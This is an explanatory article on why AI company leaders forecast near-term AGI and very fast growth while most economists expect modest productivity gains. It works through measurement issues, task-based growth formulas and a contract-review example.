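# Why AI company leaders expect AGI soon while economists forecast modest growth

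## The stages between AI capability and economic growth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that people do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could push economic growth to something like 10–15% a year (Moll and Imas, 2026, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*). Most economists' estimates for the coming decade are far smaller. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. An estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is 0.4 to 1.3 points where exposure to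 AI is high. Another, from the Wharton Budget Model, is that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035.

A date for AGI concerns what a machine can do. A growth rate concerns what a whole economy produces in a year, as far as statisticians can count it. Quite a lot has to happen between the two:

1. A system can do a task.
2. It does the task reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using.
3. Firms adopt it.
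4. They reorganise their work around it.
5. The economy produces more.
6. Statistics record the increase.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the early part of this path in much the same way in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate models from the products built on them, and people's learning to use a product from the organisational and legal changes that may have to follow. They argue that each step has its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides in the newsletter give an example from software, where a large language model is a capability and a code editor built on it is a product.

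### One task, from demonstration to output

Contract review is a good example because it is routine, expensive and done entirely in text. A reviewer checks a draft contract against a list of the client's standards, decides which standards it fails to meet, and marks the clauses that fall short.

Language models could do a good part of this by early 2024. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) tested junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and several models on ten procurement contracts, grading them against the majority view of senior lawyers. Grades were F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged problems that are real with the share of real problems flagged. A version of GPT-4 scored 0.87 at deciding whether a problem existed, the same as the outsourced reviewers and slightly above the junior lawyers'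 0.86. At finding the clause responsible, it scored 0.69, against 0.77 for the outsourced reviewers and 0.67 for the junior lawyers. The sample was small, and the study came from Onit, a legal software company with an interest in the result. But people have results like this in mind when they say that AI "can do" a job.

The system must also be reliable and cheap enough to use. The price already looks low enough. In that study, GPT-4 took 4.7 minutes and cost 25 cents per contract, while a junior lawyer took 56 minutes and cost $74. (The 99.97% saving in the study's abstract is for models that cost about two cents per contract and made more mistakes.) Prices have since fallen so far that they hardly affect the decision. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested systems on 123 contracts, and the cheapest cost about a fiftieth of a cent per contract. The test asked for 17 judgements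 on each contract, and this system got 77% right, which means nearly four wrong answers per contract. A model that cost six times as much, still well under a cent, scored five percentage points higher, which means about three wrong answers per contract.

So somebody has to check the model's work, and checking costs more than the model does. The junior lawyer's rate in the 2024 study was about $1.32 a minute. If checking takes twenty minutes, an assumption for illustration, it costs $26 and reduces the saving per contract from over 99% to about 64%. Nearly all of the remaining cost is the lawyer's time, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing more, while a model accurate enough to need only five minutes of checking would cut the cost substantially.

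*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), also from Onit, describes the same shift from capability to "production viability". It tested models on pulling 26 kinds of information out of 24 contracts. Five leading commercial models had F-scores between 0.78 and 0.82, and Onit's own smaller model scored slightly higher, at 0.84. The paper focuses less on these scores than on the obstacles to daily use: invented answers that a lawyer must catch, confidential documents that would have to be sent outside the organization, and costs that are hard to predict at high volume. Newer models will be more accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't resolve who may see the documents.

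Adoption comes next, and it is easy to overstate. The legal publisher Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells such tools, found that 92% of the legal professionals in its survey use at least one AI tool in their daily work. A lawyer who has a chatbot tidy up emails counts as a user, as does one who sends it every incoming contract. For this task, adoption means that a firm has approved a system for real contracts and decided who is responsible for its mistakes, and that its staff use it routinely.

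Even then the gain may be small. A lawyer who runs a contract through the system but still reads all of it, out of habit or because the insurer insists, saves no time. Larger savings require reorganizing the work. Sales staff might run standard contracts through the system themselves and send lawyers only the exceptions. The firm might rewrite its templates so that a machine can check them easily, or charge a fixed fee instead of billing by the hour. It might also hire fewer juniors, and then have to find another way to train the senior lawyers it will need in ten years. These changes don't require a better model, but people with different interests have to negotiate them.

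Even if the firm does all this and review drops from an hour to ten minutes, output doesn't rise until the lawyer spends the other fifty minutes on something that somebody wants, or the company closes its deals sooner and makes more sales. The faster review adds nothing to output if the contract then waits three weeks for the other party, or if the lawyer loses the job and doesn't find another.

### What the statistics measure

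The main measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* entry defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the United States or, equivalently, the value of everything produced minus the value of what producers used up in making it. Growth figures are adjusted for inflation.

GDP counts only final goods and services, so it does not count a business's contract review separately. Say a pump maker pays a law firm $74 to review a supply contract. The fee is an intermediate input, like the steel in the pump. The pump's buyer pays for it in the price, so counting it again would count it twice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook defines each industry's value added as its sales minus the energy, materials and services it buys, and the value added of all industries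 sums to GDP. If AI cuts the fee to $27, the law firm's value added falls by $47 and the pump maker's rises by $47, so GDP does not change. GDP rises only when the time or money saved leads to something extra that a final buyer pays for.

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It can rise when GDP does not, for example if producing the same number of pumps takes fewer hours of lawyers' work. GDP growth roughly equals labour productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. If AI raised productivity by 5% a year while hours fell by 2% a year, GDP would grow by about 3% a year.

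Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with all the inputs used to produce it, machines as well as labour, and captures the part of output that the measured inputs do not explain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* illustrates the difference with three companies that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers also dig a mile a day, using an excavator that costs as much as eight more workers would. Bob's labour productivity is five times Alice's, but their TFP is equal because they use the same total inputs to dig the same distance. Carlos has two workers and the same excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is 50% higher, perhaps because he schedules the work better. Similarly, if a legal department replaced eight of its ten reviewers with computing that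 cost as much as their wages, and its output stayed the same, its labour productivity would rise fivefold and its TFP would not change.

A formula from the Bureau's handbook ties the two measures together:

growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked) + (labour's share of income × growth in the skill and experience of the workforce)

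If capital earns 40% of income, capital per hour grows by 2%, skills stay the same and TFP grows by 1%, labour productivity grows by 1.8%. Forecasts are hard to compare directly because they use different measures. Acemoglu's 0.07 points refers to TFP, the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3 points to labour productivity, and the Wharton figure to the size of GDP in a given year. A forecaster who expects firms to invest heavily in data centres will forecast faster growth in labour productivity than in TFP from the same beliefs about AI.

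### Levels and growth rates

A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages. If growth rises from 2% to 3% a year, that is an increase of one percentage point, but a 50% increase in the growth rate. American labour productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so an extra percentage point would be a big change.

The size of the effect depends on how long the growth lasts, because each year's growth builds on that of earlier years.

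| Annual growth | How much larger after 10 years | How much larger after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 81% |
| 3% | 34% | 143% |
| 10% | 159% | 1,645% |
| 15% | 305% | 6,521% |

An economy growing 15% a year quadruples within a decade. For this reason, Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then converting that into a growth rate. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6%. Moll and Imas add that growth would not jump to its new rate overnight, and a slow start means growth must be faster in later years to reach the same size. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling on schedule takes about 6.1% a year over the other ten.

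The small estimates are also easier to compare as total gains over a decade. An extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year leaves productivity about 0.7% higher after ten years, and an extra 0.4 to 1.3 points leaves it roughly 4% to 13% higher. Conversely, an economy that is 1.5% larger after a decade has grown about 0.15 points faster each year.

Economists also distinguish a level effect, which makes the economy larger once, from a growth effect, which makes it grow faster every year. Cheap contract review has a level effect, because once every firm has it, the saving stops adding to growth. A level effect takes years to arrive, and during those years it looks like a growth effect. Suppose two economies would otherwise grow at 2% a year. One gets a single 10% gain, spread over ten years, while the other moves permanently to 3% growth. Both grow at about 3% for the first decade and end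 it about 10% larger than they would have been. Forty years later, the first is still 10% larger and the second is 63% larger. An economist with only the first ten years of GDP figures could not tell which economy had the growth effect, so anyone who claims one needs to explain why the gains would continue.

### When two forecasts contradict each other

One explanation for the gap between the company leaders and the economists is that they are describing different stages. Hassabis's estimate of two to three years is for AGI, at the start of the path, while the economists' GDP forecasts are for the end. Both sides would be right if AGI arrived in 2029 and growth in the early 2030s was still close to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, now says that the economy "has so much inertia" and that "we've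 all been too ambitious on timelines", Gizmodo reported.

The other explanation is that the two sides expect different outcomes for the same stage at the same date. If one person expects American GDP to grow by 10% in 2032 and another expects 2.5%, at most one of them can be right, however carefully they define their terms.

To tell which explanation applies, we need forecasts that cover the same quantity, place and date and rest on the same premise. People usually overlook the premise. An unconditional forecast reflects everything the forecaster thinks might happen, including disappointing AI progress, while a conditional forecast assumes a stated scenario. Karger and colleagues point out that any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of how capable AI becomes with a forecast of how far it spreads through the economy, and a single number does not show how much each part contributed.

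The same gap between two growth forecasts can come from a disagreement about technology or about economics. In a hypothetical example, Ann and Ben disagree only about technology. Both expect growth of 6% if AGI arrives by 2030 and 2% if it does not, but Ann gives AGI an 80% chance and Ben gives it 20%. Ann's overall forecast is therefore 5.2% and Ben's is 2.8%. Cara and Dan both give AGI a 50% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but Cara expects 8.4% growth with it and Dan expects 3.6%. Their overall forecasts are also 5.2% and 2.8%, but the difference comes entirely from their views on economics.

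Only the conditional forecasts separate the two cases. Karger and colleagues asked their forecasters for both conditional and unconditional forecasts, along with the probability of each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely it is adopted, and forecasters were told to allow for regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting new systems into old organisations. A capability counted as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and as reliably as people do it today. This standard matches the second stage in the list above, which comes after a laboratory's first successful demonstration. A company leader who dates AGI from the demonstration and an economist who dates it from the affordable, reliable product could watch the same events and still give different years.

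## What AI company leaders and economists have predicted

### Dates for AGI

Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks through a computer, and runs as millions of copies that think at least ten times as fast as people. He also calls it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Meeting this definition requires enough chips to run the copies, so a laboratory demonstration would not be enough. But a system could meet the definition before any hospital or bank had started using it.

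Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. Scaling laws are the regular improvements that developers see as they train models with more computing power. In February, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he had said powerful AI was a few years away and called it "crazy" to say that it won't happen by 2035. He doesn't treat the date as fixed. In September he argued for slowing down, and PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that "an extra year or two" could make the transition safer.

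Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, said in an April 2025 interview that he expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027 (quoted in Willison 2025). In an Oxford lecture in May 2026, published in *Import AI 458* (2026), he predicted that AI would make Nobel-level discoveries by 2027 and that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would arrive by 2028. That October he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that the singularity had begun. In the text of that speech, *Import AI 477* (2026), "singularity" means that AI is starting to speed up science as a whole, which is still a claim about what AI can do.

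Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would put AGI in 2028 or 2029. His definition is among the strictest. It requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the creativity to come up with a new scientific theory. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition before anyone used it for that work, so meeting it would not necessarily change the economy. Sam Altman's most specific dates are for AI that does research, a narrower goal than AGI. In October 2025 he set OpenAI the goals of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and an AI system that does research on its own by March 2028.

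Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, predicts when AI will surpass human intelligence rather than what work it will be able to do. At Davos in January 2026, he said he expected AI to be smarter than any individual person by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. In April 2024, he had expected AI to be smarter than any individual person in 2025 or 2026.

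None of these definitions requires firms to have adopted the system.

### What the same leaders say about growth

Amodei's figure of 10–15% a year comes from a February 2026 New York Times interview, *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* It describes what AI could do, and Moll and Imas report it without a date. But in the same interview Amodei worried that jobs would be disrupted within a "low single digit" number of years, so he presumably has the early 2030s in mind.

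Amodei has been more specific about revenue. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he found it hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions of dollars before 2030. That revenue would not all count toward GDP, since a business's spending on AI is mostly an intermediate input. But customers would not spend trillions on demonstrations, so his prediction implies wide adoption before 2030. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents his line that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" as a reminder that even superintelligent AI would face physical bottlenecks. Amodei shares that premise with the economists who forecast slow growth, but he still thinks that growth several times the present rate is possible.

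Others have gone further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas, who report both statements, interpret Douglas's as growth of 100% a year. But the quoted phrase leaves open how often the economy would double. Growth of 7.2% a year would double it once in a decade, 15% would double it twice, and 100% would double it every year.

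Clark's position has changed the most. In May 2025, he expected growth of 3–5%, not the 20–30% that some people in the industry were predicting, citing the physical world's resistance to digital change, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. A month earlier, he had expected powerful AI within two years. The two forecasts were consistent, though they fall on opposite sides of the supposed disagreement between AI company leaders and economists.

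By October 2026, Clark was citing a forecast that the American economy would reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) attributes the forecast to an internal Anthropic model. Clark conceded that it "sounds very outlandish" but said that it follows if the technology keeps improving.

The number comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's economists that works through three scenarios. Anthropic's companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, gives the dollar amounts in 2025 prices, so the $44 trillion is real GDP and excludes future inflation.

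| Scenario | US GDP at the start of 2030 | Compared with no AI | Growth over the preceding year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about $33.5 trillion | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario GDP rises by 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Spread evenly over three and a half years, that is 10.1% a year:

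1.40^(1/3.5) − 1 ≈ 0.101

However, growth rises from near 2% to 15.4% in the final year, so Amodei's range of 10–15% describes roughly the average and the end of this path. Reading "by 2030" as the end of that year gives 7.8% a year from the same 40%.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not said which scenarios are more likely either. Some of the outside economists who read a draft thought the extreme case was better understood as a thought experiment, though more than one thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic is therefore not forecasting a $44 trillion economy. Clark comes closer to forecasting one, because he expects recursively self-improving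 AI by 2028. Anthropic's page says the extreme scenario would probably require both that and fast adoption, but Clark hasn't given a comparable forecast of adoption.

### What economists and official forecasters expect

Official forecasts of total growth are much closer to the recent past. Karger and colleagues put the typical baseline from government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. These baselines already include whatever effect from AI the forecasters assume, so adding an estimate of AI's contribution alone, such as the OECD's, could count the same gain twice.

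The most useful collection of estimates of AI's contribution to economic growth is *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025). It lists studies by academics, Goldman Sachs, the Wharton Budget Model, the OECD, the IMF, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It also includes GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI. The table below gives most of Cunningham's entries and adds the figures from Clark and Amodei. Figures with a plus sign are growth that AI adds, and the others are total growth.

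| Forecast | Annual figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | +0.07 points | US TFP |
| Wharton, 2025 | +0.15 points | US productivity and GDP |
| IMF, 2025 | +0.2 points | European productivity, over five years |
| ECB, 2025 | +0.29 points | Euro-area TFP |
| OECD, 2024 | +0.25 to 0.6 points | US TFP |
| OECD, 2025 | +0.4 to 1.3 points | Labour productivity in high-exposure countries |
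| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | +0.68 to 1.3 points | Productivity |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | +1.5 points | US labour productivity, after wide adoption |
| BIS, 2024 | +2.5 points | GDP |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | +2.8 points | Productivity and output |
| Clark, May 2025 | 3–5% | Economic growth |
| Amodei, February 2026 | 10–15% | Economic growth |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18% | Output, if machines can do all work within 20 years |
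| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | 30% | World output, by 2035 |

Most economists predict between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points of extra growth, while people in and around the AI industry mostly give figures between 3% and 30%. The gap is real, but the rows use different measures, and some cover the United States while others cover Europe or the world.

Cunningham's own table also lists every entry as "excess growth", though some of the figures are total growth. He lists Korinek and Suh at +18%, but he summarizes their paper as finding that growth rises about tenfold to 18%, so the excess is about 16 percentage points. GATE's 30% is also total growth, which the GATE paper compares with a recent average of about 3%.

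The low estimates are also less independent than their number suggests. The ECB and IMF studies both use Acemoglu's method, and the IMF study keeps almost exactly his inputs. Wharton takes one important input, the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate, from the same source as Acemoglu. If that share is too low, several of these forecasts are too low. The BIS estimate of 2.5 points, higher up the table, also depends on other people's estimates. The paper assumes that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and colleagues, and then calculates the effect on GDP.

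AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. It carelessly mixes the forecasts by applying each study's growth rate to US GDP, even though Epoch's rate is for the whole world. Even at 30% a year for ten years, a $31 trillion economy would grow to about $430 trillion, so the gap approaches a quadrillion dollars only if one adds up the differences over all the years.

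### Forecasters who break the pattern

Anton Korinek is the best-known exception among economists. He and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which AI gradually becomes able to do every task. If full automation takes twenty years, growth reaches 18%, and if it takes five, output doubles every four years. These results depend on the scenarios chosen, and the paper also includes a business-as-usual scenario in which some tasks always remain beyond AI. Korinek is also the first-named author of the paper behind the $44 trillion figure. He now works at Anthropic, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) notes, so he is an industry insider as well as an economist.

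Moll and Imas are a less obvious exception. They argue against double-digit growth in their essay, but they consider 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. That is more than twice the official forecasts and about the same as Clark's figure from 2025. Even Acemoglu is hard to place. Fortune reports that in July 2026 he signed an open letter with more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, warning of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The letter called for research and safeguards but made no growth forecast, so it doesn't contradict his 0.07-point forecast, which dates from 2024 and covers ten years. A low forecast for one decade doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster thinks AI is unimportant.

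Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He also expected AI's contribution to blend into the roughly 2% growth of recent decades, as earlier computing did. Besides expecting the economy to be slow to use AGI, he disagrees with Amodei and Hassabis about the technology itself.

Tyler Cowen, an economist and the host of the podcast on which Clark gave his 3–5%, declared in April 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI, but he expects AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. By his definition, AGI arrived well before any of the leaders' dates, and growth stayed ordinary. Few people in the industry would accept o3 as AGI, but Cowen's case shows that a date for AGI is of little use in predicting growth unless the forecaster also defines AGI.

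Model builders don't always believe their models' central results. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, some of his former colleagues predict growth of about 10% a year by 2035, which is higher than most economists expect but well below the model's result. They joke that economists will call them insane for predicting so much growth, and that AI people will do the same because the figure is so low.

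Company leaders' predictions may not reflect their own employees' views. Karger and colleagues surveyed employees of AI companies, academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in all five groups was 2.5% annual growth. The employees' forecast is half a percentage point above the medium-run baseline and far below 10%. It is close to Anthropic's modest scenario, in which AI barely shows up in the economic data.

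One should be careful with such answers, though, because people may not connect what they expect from AI with what they expect from GDP. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, but not about growth. When they ran the answers of respondents who had completed every question through their model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in the year to 2030. That is more than double the figure the general public gave when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly. The samples and dates differ, and the model may leave out obstacles that people rightly consider. Still, the public's views can resemble those of AI company leaders or those of economists, depending on whether the survey asks about technology or growth.

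### Which forecasts contradict each other

Many of the pairs of predictions that look furthest apart are compatible. Some concern different stages, as when Hassabis gives a date for AGI and an economist forecasts 2% growth in 2030. Anthropic's extreme scenario and an official baseline both imply a level of US GDP at the start of 2030. But only the scenario assumes a particular path for AI, so an official forecaster who thinks that path unlikely could accept every step of the $44 trillion calculation and still forecast 2% growth.

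Annual forecasts can also differ more than the total gains they are based on, because they cover different periods. The IMF's forecast of 0.2 points a year for Europe is about three times Acemoglu's 0.07 for the United States. But the IMF expects a total gain of about 1% over five years, and Acemoglu expects at most 0.71% over ten, so most of the gap between the annual figures comes from the difference in period.

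The Goldman Sachs and Wharton forecasts also cover different periods, but they can't both be right unless businesses take half a century to adopt AI widely. Goldman's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after widespread adoption, which may not have started, while Wharton's 0.15 points cover the period to 2035. Goldman's rate would raise American productivity by about 15% within a decade, and Wharton expects AI to have added only 3.7% by 2075.

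Economists also disagree when they measure the same thing. Acemoglu and the OECD's 2024 study both estimate AI's effect on US total factor productivity over ten years. Acemoglu gives a maximum of about 0.07 percentage points a year, and the OECD's range starts at 0.25. The gap is small in absolute terms, but the OECD's lowest estimate is more than three times Acemoglu's highest.

The clearest disagreement about fast growth is between Epoch's staff, who expect growth of about 10% a year by 2035, and Moll and Imas, who call rates above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Both sides expect AI to become far more capable, so they disagree about how it will affect the economy. Amodei agrees with Epoch's staff if he means that growth of 10–15% is likely by the mid-2030s. If he means only that it is possible, Moll and Imas agree with him, since they say standard growth theory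 allows it.

A predicted date for AGI and a growth forecast can also rest on conflicting assumptions even when the numbers are compatible. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years. If Amodei is right about 2028, AI will be able to do far more than that by then. Acemoglu's estimate could then be correct only if firms adopted AI so slowly that most of that ability went unused until the mid-2030s. Amodei expects trillions in revenue before 2030, which implies faster adoption.

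For a while, GDP figures won't show which camp is right. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek told Axios that earlier signs should appear within a year or two, in how fast AI improves, how widely it spreads and how much productivity rises where people use it.

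## How economists turn AI capability into growth figures

Economists produce most of the small estimates of AI's contribution to growth by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. The product is the rise in total factor productivity (TFP). Acemoglu brought this method to the AI debate in 2024, and the IMF, ECB, OECD and Wharton studies all build on it. These economists mostly agree on the formula, so their results differ mainly because they use different inputs.

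### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication applies Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose one task makes up 5% of all costs in an economy and a new tool makes it 20% cheaper. The economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer inputs (5% × 20%), or about 1% more output with the same inputs.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, derives the general version by writing GDP as the output of every task valued at its price. For a small improvement in technology, with labour and capital fixed:

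growth of TFP ≈ sum over all tasks of (task's share of GDP × fall in the task's cost)

If only some tasks get cheaper, the total gain is their share of GDP times their average cost saving. A task that costs 20% less adds the same amount whether software takes it over or helps a worker do it faster.

The formula leaves out later adjustments, as firms use more of the cheaper task, workers change jobs and prices shift. It is still a good approximation for small changes, because workers in a competitive economy are already employed where they add the most value. Moving someone between two jobs where they add $40 an hour doesn't change total output. The adjustments start to matter when the savings are large enough to open wide gaps between what workers add in different jobs.

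### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu splits the two terms of the formula into four:

TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

= 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

The 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from an American database of occupations by how much of each task AI could do, including with software that people had yet to build on it. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if its rating is above half, and weights occupations by their total wages.

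The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated that using AI would be profitable for that share of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies the figure to language models too because he has no better source, and says the step is "not an innocuous" one. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6% of the economy's tasks.

The 27% is the average of the gains in two experiments. Noy and Zhang found that professionals finished short writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service agents resolved problems 14% faster with an AI assistant. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment, in which programmers finished a job 56% faster, because the job was unusually well suited to the tool. Including it would raise the ten-year gain to 0.89%.

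Finally, labour is only 53.5% of costs in the exposed industries, so a 27% saving on labour is a 14.4% saving overall.

The often-quoted 0.71% comes from the April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The draft put labour's share at 57%, and the change to that share accounts for the whole revision. Both versions come to about 0.07 percentage points a year.

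Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. People can recognise a good press release, but diagnosing a patient or advising a client depends on context, and it may never be clear whether the result was right. He classifies about 73% of the exposed work as easy and assumes a labour saving of 7% on the rest, half the customer service figure. These assumptions lower the gain to 0.53%. He makes clear that the 7% is a guess, since AI had not yet affected most of the hard tasks.

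GDP rises more than TFP because more productive firms invest more. If the capital stock grows in proportion to output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, here 0.57. A 0.66% TFP gain therefore raises GDP by 1.16%. If investment responds as strongly as it did to earlier automation, GDP rises by up to 1.56%.

### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel use the same four terms and get a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows the two calculations side by side and lets readers enter their own values. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's calculation and changes one input at a time.

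| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | – |

No single input explains the tenfold gap. Three differences of between one and a half and three times multiply into it.

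The largest difference is in exposure, where Aghion and Bunel's choice is the weaker one. Two studies they cite rate tasks directly and put the exposed share at 18.5% and 19.9%. They prefer the 60% estimate by Pizzinelli and colleagues, which is based on the abilities that jobs require. This broader measure includes jobs that AI might affect only slightly. Aghion and Bunel then apply a 40% saving to half of that work. The experiments measured savings on tasks that suited AI well, so combining them with such a broad measure probably overstates the gain.

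Aghion and Bunel have the stronger argument about profitability. Acemoglu treats Svanberg and colleagues' 23% as the share of exposed tasks that will be profitable to automate within ten years. Aghion and Bunel point out that this figure was calculated at current costs, and that the study has separate scenarios in which costs fall and the share rises. With computing costs falling by 22% a year, about half of the exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within a decade. Acemoglu replies that computing is only part of the cost of using AI. Contract review supports his point, because checking the model's work costs far more than running the model. But his baseline assumes that costs won't fall at all.

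The gap in labour savings comes partly from timing. The customer service agents were 14% more productive in their first month with the assistant and about 25% more productive after three months. Aghion and Bunel use the later figure and include the programmers, which brings the average to 40%.

Aghion and Bunel also choose a range for each of the first three inputs, such as 27% to 40% for labour savings. Combining the low ends gives 0.07 points a year, and the high ends give 1.24. Their second approach assumes that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as earlier technologies did. Growth rose by 1.3 points with electricity in Europe in the 1920s and by 0.8 points with computers in the United States after 1995. This comparison uses no information about AI, so it can't show whether AI is more or less important than electricity.

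Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. According to Cunningham's summary, it counts a job as exposed if AI could do at least half of its tasks, and finds that about 40% of GDP is exposed, twice Acemoglu's share. It keeps the 23%, but uses it for the share of exposed work that will *eventually* be profitable to automate, so the number means something different in each of the three forecasts. Labour savings start at about 25% and grow to 40% over several decades. Multiplying the 40% exposed, the 23% and the eventual 40% savings gives 3.7%, which matches the brief's total gain by 2075. The gain by 2035 is only 1.5%, because savings are still lower and the brief projects that only 40–50% of workers will use AI by the end of the first decade.

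In its 2024 estimate, the OECD assumes a 30% saving per task, close to Acemoglu's 27%, but finds that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth, roughly four to nine times his result. Most of the difference must therefore come from how much work AI reaches and how the gains spread. The OECD estimates exposure and adoption for each industry, then uses a model of trade between industries to calculate the effect on the whole economy. For example, cheaper software lowers a bank's costs, and cheaper banking lowers costs for other industries. Part of the gain is lost as industries that AI helps little become a larger share of the economy.

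Even some of the more optimistic estimates use the same arithmetic. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek multiplied a 30% productivity gain for cognitive workers by the 60% of the economy's value that those workers produce, and got 18%. They expected the 18% gain within ten years, which in effect assumes that every cognitive worker will benefit by then. Faster innovation, which the formula doesn't cover, adds another point of growth a year and accounts for most of the rest of their 2.8 points.

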